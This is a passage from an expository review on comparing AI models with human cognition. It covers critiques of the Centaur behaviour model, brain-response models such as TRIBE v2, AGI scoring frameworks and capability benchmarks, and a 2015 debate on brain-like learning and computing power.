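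*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Centaur has this problem. In the first test, one option gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of a simple learning model better than Llama did, but it adapted to the swap less well than Llama when making its own choices. In some runs it kept choosing the option that was now less likely to give a reward, and in others it seemed to choose at random.

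The second test was the horizon task from Psych-101. People first make four choices that the experimenter dictates, then either one or six free choices. When they have six free choices, people more often try the option they know less about, since they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as the specialised model, but its own choices did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had run the same task and found that Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8 on average) and explored to a similar degree. The two groups measured different things, and a model can score about as well as people but explore at different times.

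The third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in the training data. A person has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, then notice when the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more mistakes than people, both by continuing with the old rule and by abandoning the correct one. A specialised model predicted people's choices and reproduced their errors better than Centaur did.

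Namazova and colleagues point out that the original comparison put specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, because people learn at different speeds. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameter values to everyone in the training data and applied it to new people. Centaur could use each new person's earlier choices to adjust to them, whereas the specialised models could do so only in the limited ways their equations allowed.

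### Altered instructions and superhuman memory

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions it receives. They made three altered versions of the text for the four tasks on which it fitted people best. In the first, they deleted the instructions and kept the record of the trials. In the second, they kept only the list of choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever the rest of the text said.

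Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two when it was given only the list of choices. Its predictions were worse than with the original text in every case, so the missing information mattered. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and does not truly understand the instructions. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about these findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they had not replied when it was published.

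The test with the false instruction is less damaging than it sounds, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the participant's real choices were still in the text. If someone who was told to press J every time has just pressed another key ten times, it is sensible to predict that they will keep ignoring the instruction. The test with only the choices raises a stronger objection. On two tasks, Centaur needed only a list of key presses to beat models that represented the options and rewards. A good model should capture people's habits, such as repeating or alternating their responses, but a score that depends heavily on those habits is weak evidence about how people learn which trees to plant.

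Jeffrey Bowers, who led the 2022 critique of vision networks, and his colleagues got Centaur to recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report in *Science* (O'Grady, 2025). People usually manage about seven. The researchers could also prompt Centaur to give reaction times of one millisecond, faster than any person could respond.

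The objection about reaction times is weaker than the one about digRecall, because Binz and colleagues estimated response times from Centaur's uncertainty and never claimed that it could report them. But the *Nature* paper does describe Centaur as able to simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, and a digit-recall experiment easily can be. A transformer can look back at every digit in its input, and a small amount of extra training on human choices evidently didn't limit Centaur to recalling as few digits as people do.

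### From prediction to a theory

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues praise Psych-101 as a resource but make three objections to Centaur. Binz and colleagues had not tested the model severely, so it is unclear whether it reproduces the effects that distinguish one psychological theory from another. Its design does not impose the basic limits of the human mind. Even if it did behave like a person, psychologists would not have learned why people behave as they do.

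Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, develop the last objection. Many different mechanisms can produce the same choices, so human-like output doesn't establish a human mechanism, just as a plane's flight doesn't show how a bird flies. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task without training them on it, and the models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur had, with some differences too small to be statistically significant. They also report that models without this training can match brain activity about as well. If so, neither Centaur's fit to behaviour nor its match to brain activity on this task is strong evidence that training on ten million choices gave it a human-like mechanism.

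Binz accepts part of this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box", but that it could serve as a benchmark for new ones. O'Grady reports that Binz also sees it as a way to try out experiments before running them on people. A benchmark needs only good predictions, but trying out experiments needs a model that behaves like a person when it acts by itself, which is where Namazova and colleagues found the problems.

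The *Nature* paper gives an example of how a benchmark could lead to a theory. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Binz and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties.
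2. They turned this suggestion into equations. It fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much less well than Centaur did. On a measure of misfit that penalises extra adjustable numbers, it scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.
3. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model predicted badly. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
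4. They replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The misfit fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. Counting ratings gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. A strategy that favours reliable experts might weight the four ratings 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.75. Averaging the two strategies equally gives A a score of 1 and B about 1.38. With a typical amount of randomness in the choice, the either-or rule predicts that 27 percent of people will choose A, while the average predicts 41 percent.

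The final model is short enough to write down and makes a claim about how people decide. This answers the objection that prediction can't lead to explanation, but the explanation is in the small model, not in Centaur. It is only one example, with fewer than 100 participants and a task that already had several simple candidate theories.

### Tiny networks that researchers can read

On the same day as the Centaur paper, *Nature* published a study by Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar that took the opposite approach, using very small networks. (Ji-An and Mattar also co-wrote the Centaur paper.) They trained recurrent networks with one to four units to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted choices better than the standard cognitive models and about as well as much larger networks.

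A network with a single unit holds just one number between trials, which can stand for how much the animal currently prefers one option to the other. Researchers can therefore draw the whole strategy as a graph. For each possible event, such as choosing the left option and getting nothing, the graph shows how much the preference changes from every starting point. In the standard learning model, the value V of an option changes by

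ΔV = α(r − V)

where r is the reward and α the learning rate. This is the temporal-difference rule without the term for the next moment's value. After a choice without reward, with α at 0.5, a value of 0.8 falls by 0.4 and a value of 0.4 falls by 0.2, so the graph is a straight line. The graphs for the tiny networks often had other shapes. Some animals, for instance, learned at a rate that depended on their current preference. A theorist can see such a departure from the line and add it to the equation, much as Binz and colleagues corrected their either-or rule.

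The tiny networks trade breadth for interpretability. Each describes one individual doing one task, and its graph is easy to read only when one or two numbers are enough to summarise what the individual remembers. Nobody could draw a similar graph for a person solving a logic problem. The compact models of single V4 neurons involved the same trade-off. Small models seem to be the better source of explanations for simple tasks, while Centaur can at least show how much of people's behaviour remains to be explained across a wide variety of tasks.

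### TRIBE v2, a model of responses across the brain

In March 2026 Meta released a network that predicts fMRI activity across almost the whole brain. The company's announcement, Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), calls it a "digital twin" of human neural activity. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it works:

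1. Three existing networks process the film, sound or story that a person is watching or hearing. A video network receives the last four seconds of pictures, an audio network receives the sound, and a small version of Llama receives each word with the 1,024 words before it.
2. Twice per second, the system takes activity from several layers of each network and compresses it to 384 numbers per network. It joins these into a list of 1,152.
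3. A transformer with eight layers combines the lists over a window of 100 seconds. It can use earlier moments to predict the present one, which matters because the blood-oxygen signal lags several seconds behind the event that caused it.
4. A final layer converts the result into a prediction for each second at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain and 8,802 voxels beneath it. Each person in the training data has their own version of this layer.

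During training, the researchers randomly removed the pictures, sound or text so that the system would also work for silent films and podcasts. One time in ten, they replaced each person's own final layer with a general one. The general layer learned what people's responses have in common, and the researchers can use it for someone whose brain they have never scanned.

Meta's announcement mentions a dataset of more than 700 people. The main training used about 452 hours of recordings from 25 of them, and the tests used shorter recordings from the other 695. The researchers kept whole films and stories out of the training data, which avoids the fault that Hadidi and colleagues found in the language scores of 2021.

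### How accurate is TRIBE v2?

The strictest test was to predict how people new to the model would respond to material that was also new to it. In a set of particularly clear recordings of 176 people watching films, the model's prediction correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. A typical member's recording correlated only about half as well with that average, so the model predicted the average response better than most members' recordings did.

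This result is less impressive than it sounds, because one person's recording includes scanner noise and individual quirks that mostly cancel out in the average. A prediction has no scanner noise, so it can easily be closer to the average than one person's recording is. A correlation of 0.4 also means that the prediction accounts for only about 16 percent of the variance in the average response.

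When d'Ascoli and colleagues further trained their model on up to an hour of a new person's recordings, it predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained from scratch on the same person's data. This may be the most useful result for researchers, who can rarely keep anyone in a scanner for long.

Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the hours of brain recording used for training, with no sign of a plateau. This is compatible with the plateau in vision, which appeared when Gokce and colleagues enlarged the networks and their image collections rather than the amount of brain data.

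TRIBE v2 is harder to interpret than an ordinary brain score because its map from the networks to the brain is nonlinear. The map includes a transformer, which can do much of the computing itself. The model's success shows that the film, sound and text contain enough information to predict the recordings, but it doesn't show that Llama or the video network represents them as the brain does. A version with a linear map did significantly worse on every training dataset.

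### Experiments on a simulated brain

The researchers then repeated classic brain-imaging experiments on the model instead of people. They showed it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters for one second each, and calculated which brain areas should respond most to each category. The predicted areas matched those that neuroscientists already associate with each category. The model was trained on films and stories, which are quite unlike isolated pictures that appear every eight seconds.

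The model also reproduced results about language, such as the finding that the left side of the brain responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of words. Its predicted responses to sentences about emotional pain and sentences about physical pain differed in areas including the one where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which also responds to stories about false beliefs.

d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists could use such simulations to choose which experiments are worth running. The results so far support this only indirectly, because the right answers were already known. It would be more convincing if the model predicted something unexpected and a scan then confirmed it, as listening tests confirmed two new predictions from Griffith and colleagues' network.

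The researchers also retrained the model with only pictures, only sound or only text. Combining all three improved the accuracy of predictions most where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, by up to 50 percent. This fits the idea that the region combines information from different senses. But the model receives no information about touch, smell or balance. It also averages video features over the whole picture, which discards the position of objects and probably weakens its predictions for early visual areas, where neurons respond to particular places in the image.

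### Experts in one kind of thinking

TRIBE v2 uses one set of features to predict every brain area. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (September 2026), Sourati, Wu and colleagues tested whether a language model can be adjusted to fit one brain system better than the others. They made six "experts" from each of three language models, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract thinking and one for reasoning. They used two methods, fine-tuning the model on texts from the domain and telling it to concentrate on that domain.

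For each domain, they used a database of published brain-imaging studies to find the areas that researchers most often report for it. They then measured how well every expert predicted activity in those areas while people listened to stories or read short passages, and ranked the six experts in each region. To avoid rewarding an expert that was better everywhere, the ranking compared its accuracy inside the region with its accuracy outside. The main result is a single number:

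displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching expert

By chance, the matching expert would rank 3.5 out of 6 on average. If the six matching experts came 1st, 2nd, 2nd, 3rd, 3rd and 4th in their own regions, their average rank would be 2.5 and the displacement would be 1.

The displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of language model, method and set of recordings, and statistically significant in 12. The strongest result was 1.56, but it came from only three people. When the researchers pooled the data from all 62 people, the figures ranged from 0.17 to 0.49.

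Sourati and colleagues also checked whether any change to a model would have the same effect. They made some control models expert in subjects such as the anatomy of zebra stripes, while others learned to write like pirates. Neither kind produced a comparable match between expert and brain region. Giving a model only a list of words from each domain usually worked less well than making it an expert, but for one of the three models, the word lists worked as well or better on the recordings of people listening to stories.

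The effect is consistent but very small. In the pooled data, the matching expert's correlation with brain activity was about 0.001 higher than the other experts'. Accuracy across the whole brain hardly changed, so an average over all areas would not have shown the effect.

Prompting, which changes none of the model's weights, worked about as well as fine-tuning, so the information that made each expert fit its region must already have been in the language model. Text alone can apparently teach a network, to some degree, about functions that lie largely outside the brain's language areas. But representing what a story implies about numbers or people is not the same as calculating or dealing with people, and the participants in the brain recordings were also only listening or reading.

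### Prediction, explanation and the body

In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* the value of foundation models, discussing prediction, explanation and the role of the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported that neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work.

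Zador (2026) made the sceptical case earlier in the year in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*. In the 1950s Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how a nerve cell fires with equations in four variables. The equations predicted the shape of the electrical pulse and also explained how it arises from sodium rushing into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly. Zador argues that AI is now separating prediction from explanation. His example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes extremely well without giving people a theory they can reason with. Knauff, Butz and colleagues (2026), in *When prediction replaces explanation*, see a similar trend as a threat to psychology.

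Namazova and colleagues also use the example of AlphaFold, but they argue that because it is very useful to biologists without simulating how a protein folds, a simulator of human behaviour could be valuable without explaining anything. They criticise Centaur for not being reliable enough to be used that way.

Both points can be right, because a tool and a theory must meet different standards. A model for planning experiments only needs to predict the right results, including in experiments unlike those it learned from. A theory must also predict what would happen if some part of the brain worked differently, which TRIBE v2 can't do because its parts don't correspond to parts of a brain. Predictive models may still speed up the search for theories. In the product-rating example, Centaur helped researchers find a better equation, and the large model of V4 led to a testable circuit for detecting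 dots. In both cases, researchers still had to get from the large model to a small one they could examine.

The argument about the body is separate, since even a perfectly transparent model could leave the body out. A person watching a film in a scanner lies still, and TRIBE v2's developers acknowledge that it treats the brain as a passive observer. Outside a scanner, what animals see and feel depends on how they move, and much of the brain's work is controlling muscles. *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that models of the brain would be better if they accounted for how the body shapes brain function.

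The best example of such a model is a virtual rat that Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind described in 2024. They filmed real rats moving freely and reconstructed their movements in three dimensions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a network to reproduce those movements with a simulated rat's body in a realistic physics simulation. The network received the movement to imitate and the current state of the body, and computed the forces to apply at the joints.

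The researchers had also recorded neurons in two brain areas that help control movement, the motor cortex and part of the striatum. The network's activity predicted the activity of these neurons better than any measurement of the rats' movements did. This suggests that the areas do something like the network's task, which is to convert a desired movement into the commands that produce it. The right command depends on the body's weight, posture and contact with the ground, as well as on the movement itself. The variability of the network's activity also changed from one behaviour to another in a similar way to that of the rats' neurons.

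This is neural predictivity and not a mechanism match, since nobody disturbed corresponding parts of the network and the brain. The comparison did require a body, because the network learned to produce forces that only exist in relation to one. The virtual rat is also much narrower than Centaur or TRIBE v2. It copies movements that a real rat has already chosen, so it models how an animal carries out an action but not how it decides where to go.

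## Comparing AI with people faculty by faculty

Centaur and TRIBE v2 learned from human data, and researchers judged them by how well they predicted people. A capability match, the weakest of the four standards, requires only that an AI system can do what people can do, whatever happens inside it. It is the only standard that a human-level system has to meet. Since October 2025, two groups have tried to apply it to the whole mind. Each divided human cognition into ten broad abilities and proposed tests for all of them.

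### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a human-level system, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which also underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and finding out which scores rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points:

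| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 13 of those points came from mathematics and reasoning. Another 10 came from vision and hearing, because the version of GPT-4 that the researchers scored could not process pictures or sound.

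Neither model got any points for storing long-term memories. The sample tasks include naming someone the system met yesterday and recalling an address from earlier in the day. Users can partly make up for the missing memory by putting a long record of past work into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which one ability hides the lack of another. They argue that it is expensive and stops working when a task depends on weeks of experience.

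Most of the other lost points involve pictures, sound or made-up facts. GPT-5 got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Laura Hiscott suggest that some apparent failures of reasoning are really failures of vision. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they were given a description in words instead of the picture, and did better than most people.

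The total is less exact than it looks because the definition lists tasks but doesn't fix a set of questions, so two graders could give the same model different scores. A model can also get full marks for an ability it only partly has. GPT-5 got both points for theory of mind, but the sample question is like the easier ones in the SimpleToM stories, which are about what a shopper knows rather than what she will do.

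The list of abilities may itself have gaps. A theory built on differences between people's scores can easily miss an ability that nearly all adults have, because their scores on it hardly differ. Nobody tests whether adults know that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa, but an AI system could get that wrong.

These scores are also more than a year old, and AI has changed a great deal since. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models.

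### Why the choice of average matters

Suppose a system scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 90 percent. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0. Strengths can make up for weaknesses in the arithmetic mean, but a single score of 0 makes the geometric mean 0 however high the other scores are.

Henry Molaison came close to this profile after his operation. He kept his language and intelligence but could no longer live alone. A score of 90 percent would understate how badly his memory loss affected his life, and a score of 0 would leave out everything he could still do.

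Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. Both means belong to one family:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, as fractions, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which depends even more on the lowest scores. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives these results:

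| Measure | All ten at 90% | Nine at 100%, one at 0% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 90% | 27% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based measure | 90% | about 38% | 7% | 24% |

Fourati replaces any score of 0 with one millionth so that the formula still works when p is negative. This raises the geometric mean in the example from 0 to 25 percent, but it adds only about 2 points to the coherence-based measure.

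A system with one ability at zero can therefore never score above 38 percent, however good it is at everything else. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30 percent, a case Fourati considers, its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its coherence-based score would rise from 24 to about 54 percent. That jump seems reasonable if memory limits every other ability. But an increase from 0 to 1 percent would add about 12 points. The measure is most sensitive near zero, and the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are whole numbers out of 10, which are too coarse to distinguish 0 from 1 percent.

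Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The strongest version of GPT-5 scored about 18 percent on them. The agreement was probably a coincidence. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85 percent on the same puzzles, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), but its coherence-based score could not have been above 38 percent unless it could by then store long-term memories.

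How much a missing ability matters depends on what the system has to do, so no formula can determine it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90 percent overall but had no memory storage would be seriously impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a different list and a stricter way of testing. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, cite Marr's distinction and say that they assess what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They name eight basic faculties:

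- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once. Burnell and colleagues treat speed as something to measure across all the faculties rather than as a separate faculty, partly because speed depends on hardware.

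They object that earlier efforts lacked a robust comparison with people. Their own procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have met them in training, and they should vary in difficulty and format. An independent group should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. The sample should represent the population of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
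3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

A system that beats 700 of 1,000 adults at reasoning and 200 at memory is at the 70th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for memory. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations.

Most people would not score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5, the share would be only about one in eleven. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still match an ordinary adult overall.

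Testers also have to decide whether to allow tools. A commercial AI system can search the internet, so a history quiz may test its searching instead of its memory. If they take the search tool away, they are no longer testing the system people use. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools and giving people the same ones, though they accept that some tests will need different rules.

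The larger obstacle is a lack of good tests. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers. The only profiles in their paper describe imaginary systems, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have published one for a real system since.

### New tests and profiles in 2026

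To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, offered $200,000 for new tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the contest and added executive functions to the four neglected faculties. The results came out on June 1, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models detect their own uncertainty. Online commenters alleged that another winning entry was AI-generated.

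Turn Bench, the winner for executive functions, consists of simple games. In one group of games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. The goal changes partway through, and a good player changes plans. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the designers, describes a game in which Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. The model wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then kept building. The other group of games involves battles between creatures. Five people who tried these games found them easy, although some leading models struggled. But zxsimon doubts that scores on such games predict how well a model does real work.

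Other researchers have published profiles of real systems, though not with DeepMind's full procedure. *AwarenessBench* (2026) found that leading language models matched people on many functions but lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. The models also differed from one another much more than groups of people did, with an average range for each function of 45 points among the models and 9 among the groups. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because a group's average hides the differences between its members.

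The profiles in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) are similarly uneven. The systems' strongest abilities included language, social cognition and knowledge of facts. Their weakest included planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The order of strengths and weaknesses was much the same across systems, which suggests that the weaknesses come from something the systems share and not from one company's choices.

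*GIM* (2026) tested models on seven categories of tasks, with each task combining several kinds of thinking. A model that was good overall was usually good in nearly every category. This seems to contradict the results above, but if every task draws on several abilities, the categories overlap and their scores will tend to be similar. So a model may have uneven abilities and still score fairly evenly across the categories.

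### Getting easy questions right every time

A profile based on average scores can miss how often a system fails at something it can normally do, which is another difference from people. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests this with 544 simple prompts in 136 groups of four similar ones. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.6 percent when a model got credit for a group only if it answered all four versions correctly every time.

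Small error rates matter in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will finish a 25-step task correctly only 47 percent of the time unless it notices and corrects its errors.

Vision was again the main weakness. Visual errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, although only 58 percent of the prompts included a picture. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Khoja and Hiscott described much the same weaknesses a year earlier, but they now cause only occasional mistakes.

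### What whole tasks add

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects rather than on separate faculties. The projects are real freelance jobs that clients had paid for, and the index counts how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21 percent.

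General measures have risen quickly too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. That is a rise of 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index is useful for comparing models, but no point on its scale marks human level.

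Whole tasks show whether a system can use its abilities together. To finish a freelance project, an agent has to understand the client's instructions, plan the work, use software and check the result. Whole tasks also show how much a weakness matters in practice. An agent without lasting memory can still complete a project if the files and its own notes contain everything it needs. The same weakness would matter much more in a job where it had to get to know its colleagues and learn from last month's mistakes. A low memory score doesn't distinguish between these cases, and a set of separate projects mostly tests the first kind.

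But when an agent fails at a project, the result doesn't show why. The agent may have misread a drawing, lost track of the plan or stopped too early, and each problem needs a different remedy. Burnell and colleagues therefore see the two kinds of test as complementary, with faculty tests helping explain failures and realistic tasks helping predict economic effects. They acknowledge that researchers still have to show how well scores on the ten faculties predict performance on real work.

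The two kinds of test also compare AI with different people. Success on the Remote Labor Index means matching professionals at their own trades. An ordinary educated adult would probably fail most of the projects, since few people can do several skilled trades. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent therefore doesn't mean that it is less than halfway to human level. The same adult could easily read the colours on a neon sign or remember tomorrow what a client said today.

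## Do partial successes show that human-level AI is near or far?

In mid-2015, three years after AlexNet, two writers drew opposite conclusions from the same successes in vision and speech. Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, argued that human-level AI "could be surprisingly close". Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, argued that computers might not have enough power for it even by 2100. Some of their claims can now be checked.

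### The brain as a general learner

Cannell contrasts two theories of the brain. In one, which many evolutionary psychologists hold, evolution built a separate program for each job, such as recognising faces or finding food. In the other, evolution supplied only a general learning system, a set of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience produced the rest. Cannell defends the general learner, and his case for human-level AI depends on it:

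1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has much the same structure throughout, and each part learns whatever job its input calls for.
2. Networks trained on the job of a cortical area develop representations like that area's, so networks and the cortex learn in similar ways.
3. The functions that networks still lack will therefore yield to the same kind of learning, given the right data and enough computing power.
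4. Computing power is growing quickly, so human-level AI may arrive about when networks reach the size of a brain.

In 2015, one graphics processor could train a network with about 10 billion connections. The brain has around 100 trillion, so about 10,000 processors could train a network with that many connections, and a large company could afford those processors.

### How uniform is the cortex?

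In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noted that the areas of cortex for sight, touch and movement look nearly alike, and proposed that they all perform the same basic operation. Later experiments gave the idea some support. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from young ferrets' eyes into the pathway for hearing. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, like those in visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than normal. Some blind people find their way by the echoes of their own clicks, and brain scans show that they process these echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex.

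A reader of Cannell's essay objected that each function is in nearly the same place in everyone's brain, and that damage there can cause a specific and lasting loss, such as face blindness. Cannell replied that the brain has to store learned skills somewhere, so damage would have the same effect whether the function was learned or innate. The common location isn't a serious problem for his theory either, because the theory allows for an innate layout. If the nerves from the eyes always lead to the same place, vision will always develop there.

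In 2023 Tamar Makin and John Krakauer raised an objection that is harder to answer. They reviewed ten classic studies of brain reorganisation and concluded that the areas involved had not taken on new functions. In their view, the changed input had strengthened abilities these areas already had.

The brain as a whole is not uniform, even if the cortex is. Also in 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted cells from across the human brain into more than 3,000 groups, and much of the variety was in older structures beneath the cortex. Learning from reward also depends on the midbrain, and storing new events depends on the hippocampus. So Cannell may be roughly right about the cortex but not have described everything a human-level system needs.

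### What the resemblance between networks and cortex shows

The finding that networks predict activity in visual cortex is weaker evidence that networks and brains learn alike than it seemed when Cannell wrote, a year after the finding. Later results showed that networks with quite different designs predict activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex about equally well, and that language models given only captions do about three quarters as well as vision networks.

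Cannell also mentions that many different learning algorithms reproduce features of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data, and he counts this as proof that the cortex uses a single algorithm. If anything, this weakens his case, because features that many algorithms produce can't show which one the cortex uses, or whether it uses only one.

But his conclusion could hold without this step. If one general learning method succeeds at task after task, it may reach human level whether or not brains learn the same way.

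### More computing power

Dettmers thought the necessary computing power was a long way off. He treated each branching neuron as a small convolutional network and counted the operations. This gave at least 10²¹ operations per second for the whole brain, most of them in the densely packed cerebellum. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached about 0.58 × 10¹⁵ on a practical test. Closing that gap, a factor of nearly two million, would take 21 doublings. Computers would reach the brain's level in 2053 at one doubling every 1.8 years, which Dettmers gives as the average of the previous 60 years, or in 2078 at one every three years. Because his count left out many processes inside neurons, he thought a date after 2100 was plausible.

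AI hardware has grown faster than that. In 2024 the company xAI assembled 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which can each perform roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, for a total of about 10²⁰. This comparison favors the chips, since networks rarely use the chips' full speed and Dettmers chose a more demanding test. Even so, most of a gap that he expected to last for decades had apparently closed in nine years.

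Dettmers's estimate for the brain may also be much too high. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. Some functions clearly need far less computation. A language model with 70 billion weights, like the one behind Centaur, performs about 140 billion operations for each word fragment, or about 3 × 10¹² per second at 20 fragments per second. Dettmers's figure for the whole brain is nearly 400 million times higher.

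Dettmers thought it arrogant to reply that better algorithms might need less computing power than the brain. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and evolution has optimised its circuits because neurons use a lot of energy. He compared this to combining 10,000 different network designs, and doubted that a simple general design could do as much. This was a reasonable guess in 2015, when each task usually had its own network. Since then, engineers have used one design, the transformer, for text, images and sound, and a single model can write programs, read charts and hold a conversation. For these functions, at least, Dettmers overestimated how much variety a system needs.

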